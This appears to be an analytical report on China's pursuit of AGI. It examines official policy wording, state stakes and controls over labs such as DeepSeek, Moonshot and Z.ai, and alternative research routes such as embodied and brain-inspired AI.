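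A brief mention by the Politburo can set a lot of people to work. Officials took its vague term and applied it to AI that already existed. Shanghai's notice used the Politburo's phrase in its introduction, but its measures were about large language models. The city of Beijing's measures were also mainly for teams building large models, though Heide notes that the city also wanted research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. This kind of help could be useful to a lab trying to build AGI or to a company that makes customer-service software.

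In DigiChina's forum, Charles Sun of Yale describes a more precise way in which the five-year plan directs money, pointing to phrases about government purchases of computing services and home-grown products. The finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20 per cent price advantage in government purchasing. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips. Z.ai adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final because public-sector buyers increasingly expected it.

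Those phrases are powerful because they are linked to contracts and bills, while the AGI clause isn't linked to anything similar. An official could cite the clause to support funding AGI research, but would miss no target by ignoring it. It could become more important if the feasibility studies for very large clusters led to construction, or if a ministry published an AGI programme with its own budget.

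### Whether policy led or followed

If the Chinese state set the goal of AGI, it should have announced that goal before the breakthroughs that made AGI seem possible. This can be checked against the Carnegie study by Singer and Sheehan, who divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. They argue that Beijing supports growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong. A weak economy also pushes Beijing to support growth, because it makes tough regulation more costly.

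| Period | Technology and economy | Main policy | Mentions of 通用人工智能 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | China behind but catching up; growth about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation | One research topic in the 2017 plan |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confidence high, especially in facial recognition; growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Fines for technology companies, rules for algorithms | Rare |
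| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shock of ChatGPT; growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Looser AI rules, more support | Politburo sentence, ministry competition |
| Early 2025 onwards | Confidence restored by DeepSeek; economy still weak | Wider use of AI, some new controls | Clause in the five-year plan |

The two most important turning points came from outside the government. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能 five months later. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the Politburo held its study session three months later. In both cases the models probably changed the policy, since Chinese policy didn't cause ChatGPT and DeepSeek's owner had paid for R1. According to The Star, a think tank under Xinhua also concluded in 2023 that ChatGPT had sped up China's AI effort.

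The rules for chatbots also suggest that China's internet regulator wasn't following a settled AGI strategy. In April 2023, the same month as the Politburo's sentence, the regulator proposed that all training data and AI output meet a standard of "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Chinese scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was softer.

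The effect of ChatGPT is hard to isolate because the American chip controls, a property crisis and protests against Covid lockdowns all came within months of its release. The Politburo's sentence appeared among measures to revive the economy, which suggests that slow growth was part of the reason for it. The theory also fits its first period less well than the later ones. Singer and Sheehan say that technological confidence and economic growth moved together before 2025, but between 2017 and 2020 the economy was growing steadily while Beijing still thought it was behind in AI.

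Some official interest came before either shock, as the 2017 research topic and the state's backing for BIGAI show. ChatGPT seems to have moved the idea of general AI from scientists' research lists to the Politburo's agenda. It is harder to tell what prompted the AGI clause in the five-year plan, which appeared on a fixed timetable more than a year after R1. The clause could be a late reaction to DeepSeek or simply the result of scientists lobbying for their field.

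Singer and Sheehan's 2025 study left open whether Beijing would prioritize control or growth after DeepSeek's success. Beijing has since chosen some of both: AI Plus pushes for rapid adoption, while the October 2026 guidelines combine more support with closer supervision. The new supervision is partly about safety, but much of it is about wasted money rather than the ideological concerns behind the 2020 to 2022 campaign.

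### What public documents leave out

Published plans are compromises between agencies, and they don't record what individual leaders believe. The clause about exploring pathways would fit whether Xi privately expects AGI by 2030 or thinks the idea is foolish. The plans also don't show how much money, if any, went to AGI specifically. Military and intelligence programmes are even harder to see, since a government with a secret AGI project would have good reason to leave it out of a public plan.

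China's official plans also leave out some of its policy towards the labs. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports because they knew things that could count as state secrets. Beijing may therefore take frontier AI more seriously than its published wording suggests, though a government can guard a valuable company's secrets without sharing the company's ambitions.

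A large secret programme would still be hard to hide completely. It would need researchers, electricity and many advanced chips, and China's leading labs complain that they can't get enough chips. Satellite images and chip shipments can reveal a data centre that no document mentions. The lack of a published AGI programme is therefore weak evidence about what Beijing wants. A continuing chip shortage at the best labs is somewhat stronger evidence that the state hasn't yet organised its chips around AGI.

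## How far the AGI labs depend on the state and answer to it

Besides making policy, the Chinese state owns shares in some of the labs, supplies computing power, buys AI software, licenses chatbots and decides which researchers may travel abroad. Such ties can be support, which a lab could turn down; influence, which leads a lab to change its plans to please officials; or command, which a lab has to obey. People who describe Chinese AI as a state project often treat support, such as a government fund's stake in a lab, as proof of command.

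### DeepSeek's investors and their votes

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, and Liang Wenfeng set the terms when it did. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion*, investors such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes and can't sell for five years. The state's National AI Industry Investment Fund, however, bought its stake directly and kept its voting rights. The fund is also exempt from the five-year rule, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which notes that Reuters could not verify the details.

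The national fund owned just 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek, so it can't outvote anyone, though a newsletter article, CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, treats its vote as the most important part of the deal. WireScreen calculated in August 2026 that Liang had 81.6 per cent of the economic interest in DeepSeek's Hangzhou company. Pony Ma, a founder of Tencent, had 1.7 per cent, about six times the state's share. The fund's managers may still have more influence than their shares alone would give them, because few Chinese founders would want to offend a national fund. But the reports of the deal don't mention a veto over DeepSeek's decisions.

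The second round, which Chinese media reported as complete at the end of October, was about twice as large as the first. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms group, and CITIC Securities, a state-owned investment bank, each put in 8 billion yuan. A Taiwanese article, 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*, cites figures on who invested from The Information, an American technology publication. State-linked investors supplied 27 per cent of this round, up from 2 per cent of the first. They supplied 18.8 per cent of the two rounds combined, compared with 41.9 per cent from technology companies.

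The extra state money did not give the state more votes in DeepSeek. In November the corporate registry showed 31 new investors in a partnership that owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek's main company. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that they have no voting rights, as in the first round. Liang owns 99 per cent of the firm that manages the partnership. China Mobile's 8 billion yuan therefore bought about 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek and no formal say in running it. State-linked investors together probably own around 5 per cent, excluding any government money in private investment funds.

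State investors also had little room to bargain. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports that one state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules didn't allow it to invest through the partnership. DeepSeek checked prospective investors' names and turned at least one away. Some who asked for better terms found that they could not negotiate. These accounts come from unnamed people close to the deal, but they fit the registry records. State investors would be unlikely to accept such terms if the state already commanded DeepSeek.

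### Ownership at the other companies

Moonshot has much more state money behind it, although most of it is hard to see. WireScreen found 13 direct shareholders in Moonshot's Beijing company, none of them a government body. But when it traced the investors behind each shareholder back to the ultimate owners, it found 18 government bodies with a combined stake of 18.1 per cent. The national pension fund had 7.4 per cent and Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7 per cent, while some district offices had as little as 0.1 per cent.

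These 18 bodies are not equivalent to a single shareholder with 18.1 per cent of the votes. A pension fund wants a good return, and a city finance bureau may know little about a company it partly owns through two or three layers of funds. Yang Zhilin, the founder, owns 51.8 per cent. WireScreen also covers only the Chinese operating company. Many of these labs have had a holding company abroad, whose owners don't appear in Chinese records, so the state's share of the whole business could be different.

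In a May 2026 funding round, Moonshot took money more openly from state investors, including Beijing's AI investment fund, a fund under the Shanghai state investment company Guosheng, and China Mobile. The state-run newspaper China Daily called such investments "a strategic national move" (Cheng, 2026, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*). But the venture arm of Meituan, a private food-delivery company, led the round, and the article mentions no special rights for the state investors. Moonshot had raised more than $3.9 billion since the start of the year.

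Z.ai's state investors are easier to see because its listing prospectus names them.

| Company | State-linked ownership | How the state invested | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28% in August 2026, about 5% after the second round | One small direct stake; the rest through a partnership without votes | Liang Wenfeng |
| Moonshot | 18.1% across 18 government bodies in August 2026 | Through funds and partnerships | Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% |
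| Z.ai | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University | Stakes named in the listing prospectus | Eight shareholders who act together, with 30.2% |

Control of Z.ai is less secure than control of the other two labs, because the group of eight holds well under half the shares. But the state bodies and Tsinghua together hold less than a third as many shares as the group. Stock-market investors can also now punish Z.ai for disappointing results, which state shareholders with a few per cent can't easily do.

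Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, found a similar pattern among older companies. They used annual reports, company websites and official announcements to work out the state's stake in 15 companies that the science ministry had named "national champions" between 2017 and 2019. The average stake was 6.17 per cent, but the median was zero because for ten of the 15, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, the company they examined had no state shareholder.

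The sample includes none of the four young AGI labs, and Cheng and Lim didn't trace shareholders through layers of funds as WireScreen did. Their method might have found no state stake in Moonshot either. They also generally counted shares in the parent company, so their figures can miss stakes in subsidiaries. They write that the state owns shares in only three of the companies, but their table lists five. The finding that the state rarely has a majority still holds, since the state's largest stake, in the camera maker Hikvision, is 41.6 per cent.

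A small stake can carry a lot of power if it comes with special rights. Chinese officials have used "golden shares", which are often about 1 per cent of a company and can include a veto over investment plans or senior appointments. A fund under the internet regulator has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, and Cheng and Lim say such arrangements often include access to the board. This is closer to state command than anything known about DeepSeek's share structure. But the stakes are in particular subsidiaries, and Cheng and Lim don't connect them with the teams that build advanced models.

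China Mobile's stake in iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, shows what a state investor can get with ordinary shares. China Mobile agreed more than a decade ago to buy 15 per cent, and its stake later fell to about 12 per cent. It has a representative on iFlytek's board and can nominate a member of the committee that advises on strategy, large investments and research priorities. China Mobile got no votes at DeepSeek. Cheng and Lim argue that companies with state directors learn what officials expect and act on it without orders. This seems likely, but their discussion of shareholdings doesn't identify a research decision that changed as a result.

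### Money and computing power

Alibaba and Tencent need state money least because they can pay for AI from their existing businesses. Tencent put 20 billion yuan into DeepSeek over the two rounds, about 20 times what the national AI fund put into the first. But a profitable company can still be vulnerable to officials, as Alibaba was in 2021, when it had to pay a record fine to the competition regulator.

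DeepSeek could probably have managed without state money as well. Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports that strong demand nearly doubled DeepSeek's second round from the original target. State-linked investors supplied roughly 28 billion yuan of that round, but other investors apparently wanted to take part, so the state-linked money counts as support. DeepSeek also plans to list its shares in Shanghai early in 2027, which would give it another source of capital.

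Z.ai's state funding came with a local purpose. In December 2024 the company received 3 billion yuan from Zhongguancun Science City, an investor from Beijing's main technology district. Early the next year it raised more than 1 billion yuan in a round that included two government-supported investors from Hangzhou. Verdict's *Zhipu AI raises $137m to enhance AI models* reports that Z.ai would use the money partly to support businesses in Hangzhou's province and the surrounding region. This is state influence, but it has more to do with regional growth than with AGI.

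Local governments also pay companies to register new models. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its top reward from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million in 2025, and Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for certain foundation models. Hangzhou's reward is only about 0.05 per cent of what DeepSeek raised in its second round, but a few million yuan can matter to a small developer. MiniMax said it spent about $535,000 renting the computing power to train its M1 model, which Xuhui's largest reward would have covered.

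Supplying computing power may give the state more influence than investing money, because a lab can raise money from several investors but has fewer alternatives if it can't get enough chips. China Mobile runs large cloud data centres, and Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that the partnership could give Moonshot a more stable supply of computing power. It could also put Moonshot's AI agents into telecoms services with hundreds of millions of users. These were predictions, not terms of the deal. If Moonshot came to rely on China Mobile's computers, it would find the company's wishes harder to ignore than those of a shareholder with a stake of a few per cent.

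DeepSeek is trying to avoid that position by spending its own money on computing infrastructure in China. It still uses Nvidia chips for its most complex training, so for now depending on foreign hardware probably constrains it more than depending on any state supplier.

### Government customers and the model registry

A government that buys a lot of software can influence what companies make. Z.ai is fairly exposed to this influence because it adapted its models to Chinese chips with public-sector buyers in mind. MiniMax is much less exposed because it earns most of its revenue abroad. DeepSeek told investors in September 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, but that figure doesn't show how much came from public bodies.

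Cheng and Lim are sceptical of the argument that government contracts also help AI companies by giving them huge amounts of official data. They point out that contracts and regulations restrict what companies can do with government data, and that developers often use public, synthetic or company-owned data instead. If that is also true of language models, state contracts bring revenue and some pressure to please the buyer, but no special advantage in developing AGI.

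China's official model registry gives a broader picture of who builds and uses AI in the country. Since 2023, developers have had to file generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these records, covering the period up to November 2025. The records come in two sets, one listing models and the organisations that built or deployed them, and the other listing particular functions, such as generating video or text.

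Private companies dominated model development and deployment throughout the period. State bodies became more active but remained secondary. China Mobile had three models, China Telecom five, and the part-state-owned computer maker Inspur seven. Most universities and government offices built models for narrow subjects such as civil engineering or trade law. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants and state-controlled banks seven customer-service assistants, which isn't many for such a large public sector.

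Qian concludes that China has a decentralised market rather than a government-run sprint to AGI. The records are good evidence that the market is decentralised, but they are less useful for ruling out a government-run sprint, because they count models without measuring how much money or computing power went into each. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together count as one entry, the same as an unremarkable chatbot from a local company. The records also leave out military projects and models for use inside one company.

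The registry also doesn't show how much state money is invested in a private company. Moonshot would count as private whether government bodies owned 18 per cent of it or none. The local rewards also give companies a reason to file models that few people need. Even so, if state bodies secretly ran most of China's public AI industry, they would probably file more of its models.

### Licences and investigations

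Licensing is a clear example of state control over the labs. Baidu, one of China's most powerful technology companies, showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until the end of August, about two weeks after China's new rules for generative AI took effect.

Approval has since become more routine. Qian found that filing usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a service based on an existing one. Developers have to finish a model before they submit it, so the process delays sales more than research. In practice, they rarely file again when they update a model. A lab can therefore train a much better model without seeking approval first, although regulators could presumably tighten this.

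Local officials can also help companies by being lenient. Wuhan allowed Baidu to run fully driverless taxis in 2022, before China had national rules on who was liable for accidents, and by 2024 Baidu had more than 400 there. Meituan began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 and received national approval only in 2023. These cases concern vehicles and drones rather than AGI, but they show that central control is not always strict, and that a city hoping to attract a famous company may let it operate long before Beijing finishes writing the rules.

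In September 2026 China's internet regulator began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. The investigation followed Anthropic's claim that the two labs had sent users' data to its Claude models, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Officials questioned executives and staff at the companies' offices. The officials feared that the data might have exposed military, police and company secrets, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*.

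The investigation happened while DeepSeek was still raising its second round. State-linked companies still went on to supply more than a quarter of the money, but being partly state-funded did not protect DeepSeek from the regulator. Different parts of the Chinese government want different things from the labs. The investigation could affect the labs' research if regulators made them stop using American models to train their own, but the reports describe interviews rather than any such order.

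### Meetings with leaders and political positions

Liang's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping in early 2025 gave the leaders a chance to tell him what they wanted and let him ask for things in return. It is hard to tell which mattered more without knowing what they said in private.

Political access often lets executives influence the state and the state influence them. Robin Li of Baidu has sat on China's top political advisory body, where in 2022 he proposed measures to speed up the commercial rollout of self-driving cars. Pony Ma of Tencent submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature, many of them on the digital economy. Both men were asking the state to make their own businesses easier to run. Cheng and Lim are probably right that such positions also make executives more attentive to what officials want, especially since a founder with access has more to lose.

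Companies clearly value good relations with officials. Cheng and Lim cite a study of 6,541 annual observations of Chinese firms between 2007 and 2018, which found that companies spent more on entertainment and donations when a new local leader took office. They also cite research that found all but five of the founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies had formal ties to the Party or the state. The young labs may have fewer such ties. Of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI whom The Wire China profiled in February 2025, seven were Party members, and only one of those seven was a chief executive, according to WireScreen. The others were officials and laboratory directors.

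Party membership is a poor measure of obedience, because an executive who has never joined can still lose a licence or permission to travel.

### Limits on travel and foreign sale

Travel restrictions give the state direct power over the people the labs most depend on. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, says that some founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before going abroad. Previously, some AI engineers only had to report their travel plans. Officials decide who needs approval by how important they consider each person to the country, not only by job title, and it isn't clear how many people are affected.

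In late September Bloomberg reported that the restrictions had grown. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need permission to travel, even for short trips, according to a summary of the report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The details are uncertain because the sources were anonymous and the government has published no list, but the general policy is public. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* explains a State Council regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 and allows officials to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers national, industrial or technological security.

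Officials don't always have to notify people who are banned from leaving China, so someone might learn of a ban at the airport. The internet regulator has said that the rules won't affect ordinary people with legitimate reasons to travel. Legal experts quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) worry that terms such as "technology security" are broad enough to cover almost anything. The uncertainty alone could give an AI researcher a reason to avoid foreign collaborators.

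The state has similar power over the sale of companies. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users, and had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion in December 2025 and completed the deal early in 2026. In March, Chinese authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country, and in April China's economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the purchase. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a person familiar with the decision who thought the order was mostly a warning, because completed deals are so hard to reverse.

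In August, after China ordered the reversal of Meta's $2bn purchase of Manus, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and told some users that they might lose their data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Manus isn't an AGI lab, but the case is relevant to companies that are. Beijing forced a foreign buyer to give up a company registered outside China, apparently because Chinese teams had developed the technology in China. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* adds that Moonshot, StepFun (another young lab, in Shanghai) and ByteDance reportedly need government approval before they accept American investment.

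The state can give these companies orders even when a founder owns most of the shares. Liang's 81.6 per cent stake didn't exempt DeepSeek's staff from needing permission to travel. But the orders mostly prevent things, such as a public launch without a licence, a trip abroad or a sale to Meta. None of them told a lab to pursue AGI or to build a particular kind of model. Beijing's pressure on labs to use Chinese chips comes closest to that.

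The restrictions could hinder an AGI programme. Ambitious researchers may leave China early in their careers to avoid them, and a lab that can't take American money has fewer ways to pay for computing power. A government might accept these drawbacks to keep its best people and technology at home, whether it wanted AGI or cared only about national security, so the restrictions are poor evidence of what Beijing wants from the labs.

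### Whether the money or the goal came first

State money reached DeepSeek long after Liang had begun talking publicly about AGI. By February 2025 two state investors, China Investment Corporation and the national pension fund, had approached DeepSeek about investing, according to Euro2day's *H Αlibaba εξετάζει επένδυση στην DeepSeek*, summarising reporting by The Information. DeepSeek did not close its first outside round until 16 months later, and Liang put about 20 times as much into that round as the national AI fund did.

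Sources disagree about why DeepSeek finally raised money. The 2025 report said DeepSeek needed more chips and servers for its growing number of users. CIW argues that it raised money in 2026 mainly to keep staff, because a funding round puts a price on the shares a company can offer them. Several researchers had left for companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance. CIW is a weaker source and probably goes too far in ruling out a chip shortage, since Liang called computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint. Either way, DeepSeek was already pursuing AGI when these needs arose.

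The evidence on Moonshot supports the same conclusion but is less complete. Yang had named AGI as his goal by early 2025, more than a year before the state funds and China Mobile openly invested. Some state money may have arrived much earlier through venture funds, though, and WireScreen's August 2026 snapshot doesn't date each holding. Moonshot may therefore have had some state money when it chose its goal, but a pension fund's indirect stake is an unlikely reason for Yang to want AGI.

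Z.ai is harder to separate from the state because it grew out of a public university. It received large investments from Beijing and Hangzhou about five years after its founding in 2019, so they can't explain why it began. But public money had paid for the university department, and probably for much of the research, that made the company possible. This was important support, similar to what American AI companies got from publicly funded universities, but it doesn't show that officials chose AGI as Z.ai's goal.

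The state-backed institutes are different. BIGAI had government backing and the goal of general intelligence from the day it opened. Zhu Songchun brought his own ideas about how to reach that goal, but the institute probably would not have been founded without state money.

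## Whether robots, brain-inspired AI and applications are a choice or a response to scarce chips

DeepSeek and Moonshot are pursuing AGI by training large language models. BIGAI and several other state-backed institutes doubt that language models alone will lead to AGI, so they also work on robots, simulated worlds and systems modelled on the brain. Some of this work needs far fewer advanced chips than a frontier language model does, which makes it look like a way around American export controls. But the scientists may simply believe in it, and it also suits China's strength in manufacturing and the Party's wish for AI that it can control.

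Much of the English-language evidence comes from three studies that CSET published in 2025, on Chinese criticism of language models, on the city of Wuhan and on embodied AI. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou worked on all three, so the studies shouldn't count as three independent opinions. The studies draw on many Chinese sources that few foreign analysts read. Each recommends closer American monitoring of Chinese science, which is the authors' own line of work.

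### How the three routes work

Embodied AI learns by acting. A language model learns about cups only from descriptions and pictures, whereas a robot can pick one up, drop it and record what happens. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists the advantages that supporters expect: robots can correct their mistakes against the physical world, draw endless new data from it, and share what they learn over a network. Chinese researchers also use the term "embodied AI" for agents with virtual bodies in simulations.

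Brain-inspired AI copies some of the brain's mechanisms. In a spiking neural network, each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and, like a nerve cell, sends a signal only when the total passes a threshold. A neuron that stays silent needs almost no calculation, so a suitable chip could save a lot of electricity. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. With their method, about 69 per cent of the possible signals were not sent.

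Pan and colleagues also changed how the model relates each word to earlier ones. In a standard language model, the computation for this step grows with the square of the text's length, so ten times as much text takes about 100 times as much computation. In their smaller model, it takes only about ten times as much. Given 4 million tokens (words or parts of words), that model began its answer more than 100 times sooner than a standard model. The electricity savings are less certain because they depend on chips designed for spiking signals. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), about the next version, describes the first model's 40-fold energy saving as theoretical.

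Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's director, takes the "value-driven" route. *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, his abstract for a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes an agent in terms of its cognitive architecture, skills and values. The values give the agent goals, and it makes plans from those goals. Zhu's example is TongTong, a little girl in a virtual world, whose intelligence he puts at the level of a three- or four-year-old child, based on a test his team designed.

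In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) define a task as a change from one set of possible situations to another, such as from any untidy table to any tidy one. They argue that if 100 tasks aren't enough to make a system general, then 101 aren't either, so a general system must handle tasks that nobody listed in advance. It therefore has to find tasks for itself, and it needs values to decide which ones matter. For example, a household robot should respond to a crying baby, keep a hundred-dollar note that has fallen next to spilled coffee, and refuse to give a small child sharp scissors. This is a good argument that a general system needs priorities, but it is less persuasive against language models, since developers can train those to follow priorities too.

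### Chinese doubts about language models

CSET's study of these doubts, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, begins with public statements by leading scientists. Zhu treats language models as a dead end, comparing China's models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the moon. Huang Tiejun, who founded BAAI, instead wants to combine language models with embodied and brain-inspired AI. Tang Jie of Z.ai thinks that larger models still have a long way to go, but that human-level AI must also be "embodied in the world".

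The team then looked for research that matched these statements. They searched CSET's collection of papers for Chinese-led work since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and language models, and found about 35 papers. Web searches added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic, and an expert reviewed the other 63. The study lists 24 as examples of work on the problems that stop language models from becoming general.

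The team searched for papers on the subject and then picked out good examples. This can show that the research exists and that some of the scientists who criticise language models in public also publish on alternatives, but not how common such research is or how much money it gets. They didn't run the same search on American papers, so the list doesn't show that Chinese scientists are more doubtful about language models than American ones. The team says the Chinese criticisms resemble those made abroad.

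The list also covers a narrower group than it seems to. Zhu co-wrote six of the 24 papers. Several others are about improving language models, including a survey of false answers and a paper on more efficient fine-tuning. Tang and Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, co-wrote another on controlling what a model writes. Researchers who study the faults of language models may well want to fix them.

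CSET also argued that language models had no real mechanism for reasoning, and compared attempts to improve them to a game of whack-a-mole. That view was respectable in early 2025, but it became outdated in 2026, when language models solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The doubts about physical and social skills are harder to settle with mathematical results, because a proof doesn't require a body. *TongSIM* (2025), which introduces a simulator with 115 indoor scenes, found that agents driven by language models that also process images were still poor at long-term planning, complex spatial reasoning and following social norms.

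The city of Beijing's 2023 measures give a rough idea of how much weight the alternatives to large language models carry. CSET points out that the relevant part had five items, of which four were about large language models and one included embodied and brain-inspired systems.

### The Wuhan project

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, argue that Wuhan is a test site for a different kind of AGI, an alternative to the usual large models. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local high-tech zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry, science and commerce. A computing centre opened the same month, and by late 2024 it had 400 petaflops of capacity and served about 300 companies. It also hosts Zidong Taichu, a large model with a claimed 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so large models are also part of Wuhan's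 approach.

The second project began in November 2022, when Peking University set up an institute in Wuhan with Zhu as its chief scientist. Its main product is a "large-scale social simulator", in which software agents interact in a three-dimensional virtual city. Chen Shuo, who runs a BIGAI laboratory for such agents, said in 2025 that the simulated society contained millions of people. Zhu said it could give officials early warnings, monitor people's movements, and allow experiments that nobody could run on a real society. Hannas and colleagues expect the AI to learn from the people it helps govern, and to develop towards AGI as it does so.

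The study's evidence, mainly official announcements, news reports and institute websites, is good evidence that the simulator exists and that its makers want to use it for governing cities. The prediction about AGI is much less secure, because it depends on the developers' own descriptions, and the study gives no test results showing that the simulator has any general ability. A local industry association counted 995 AI companies in Wuhan in 2023, which is impressive but is better evidence of AI's diffusion than of progress toward AGI.

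Wuhan is also a poor example of a city avoiding the need for chips. It was due to have 30 exaflops of computing capacity in 2025, about 75 times that of the AI centre and, according to the study, the highest concentration in any Chinese city. Much of it serves ordinary scientific and commercial computing, but a city that expected AI to need little computing power would not plan for this much.

### The ideological case for AI with values

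CSET's first study presents the political argument for Zhu's approach. A language model's inner workings are hard to inspect and its answers are hard to censor reliably, while an AI with the right values built in would need fewer restrictions afterwards. The study concludes that such a system could both compete with American AI and strengthen the Party's ideology. Johnson's essay for the Jamestown Foundation argues that a successful AGI programme would tie the models to Party rule and affect how China exports them. The Wuhan study describes the AI there as already "imbued" with the Party's values.

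Zhu's published work offers less support for that last claim. Peng and colleagues, who include Zhu, draw their five levels of values from psychology, citing Maslow's hierarchy of needs and the Schwartz Value Survey. The levels run from survival to the good of the group. They want AI to follow the values of human society, not those of "specific individuals or organizations", and they want separate systems to restrain it.

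This doesn't settle the matter, because an English-language paper would be an odd place to announce a plan for Party-controlled AI. Someone in Beijing would also have to decide what human society values, and officials would surely have views on that. Zhu, who sits on China's top political advisory body, says a model's grasp of human values determines whether it is safe to use in areas important to the national economy. It is reasonable to think that the potential for political control attracts officials to his work, but claiming that Party values are already built into the system would require much stronger evidence.

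Regulators have registered a great many AI services and made developers responsible for what their models say. If the Party thought language models were too dangerous to control, it would have been slower to allow them. Complying with the rules takes companies time and money, but the rules mean the Party doesn't need value-driven AI to have AI it can tolerate.

### Robots, industry and an ageing population

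China would want robots even if it had all the chips it could use, because it has the factories to build them and problems they could help solve. Chinese companies already make many of the parts and can manufacture cheaply on a large scale, which Brookings regards as a sizeable advantage in physical AI. Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot are racing to produce humanoid robots by the thousand. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, writes that Beijing expects AI to help it cope with an ageing population and to modernise industries such as mining and chemicals.

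*China's Embodied AI* traces official support from 2023 onwards. In February 2025 the city of Beijing published a plan to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots and build a robotics industry worth 100 billion yuan. The following month, the premier's annual work report mentioned embodied AI for the first time. Most of the plans are about products and factories, though a grading guide from the national standards library in October 2024 made AGI the final stage of embodied intelligence.

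Hannas and colleagues also counted academic papers on embodied AI by Chinese scholars between January 2022 and September 2025. They found a brief rise in the first quarter of 2023, continuous growth from the next quarter, and a sharp increase in the second quarter of 2025. They link the first rise to the opening of robot centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but by their own timeline the Beijing centre opened in November 2023, too late to have caused it. The numbers are also small. Tsinghua published the most, with 43 papers in nearly four years. Without a figure for all AI papers, it's hard to tell whether researchers were turning to embodied AI or publishing more on AI in general.

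Embodied AI isn't a clear alternative to language models. In November 2023 the industry ministry wanted humanoid robots to have "brains" based on large AI models. Pu Muming, a prominent neuroscientist, also thinks a language model can serve as a robot's brain. This approach still requires chips to train the models. There are exceptions, such as a humanoid from a Chengdu centre that runs several small models on board and avoids heavy cloud computing.

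Hannas and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell how much of this research will speed up AGI and how much will only produce better robots. Most of it seems more likely to only produce better robots, given what the plans fund.

### What existed before the chip controls

If scarce chips explain these choices, the programmes should have started or grown after October 2022. Several of the most important ones are older.

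| Route | Before October 2022 | After October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI | Research priority for brain science in 2006; Tsinghua centre in 2014; China Brain Project in 2016 | SpikingBrain models on Chinese chips, from 2025 |
| Value-driven AI | Zhu advocates it from 2010; BIGAI opens in 2020 | Tong Test; social simulator |
| Wuhan general AI platform | Announced in May 2021 | Computing centre expands from 100 to 400 petaflops by 2024 |
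| Embodied AI | Tsinghua laboratory for intelligent systems in 1988 | City and ministry plans from 2023; national work report in 2025 |
| Applications | A principle of the 2017 AI plan | AI Plus in 2025 |

Brain-inspired AI has the longest record of state support. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project*, found 30 institutes that specialised in brain-inspired AI, brain mapping or brain-computer interfaces. They also report that the 2017 AI plan uses the word "brain" 27 times, although it mentions AGI only once. Some of the money was for medicine and basic neuroscience, so not all of it counts as AGI research. But in a survey that Hannas and Chang cite, 74 per cent of Chinese AI scientists believed that brain-inspired work would lead to general AI. The survey predates ChatGPT, which may have changed some minds.

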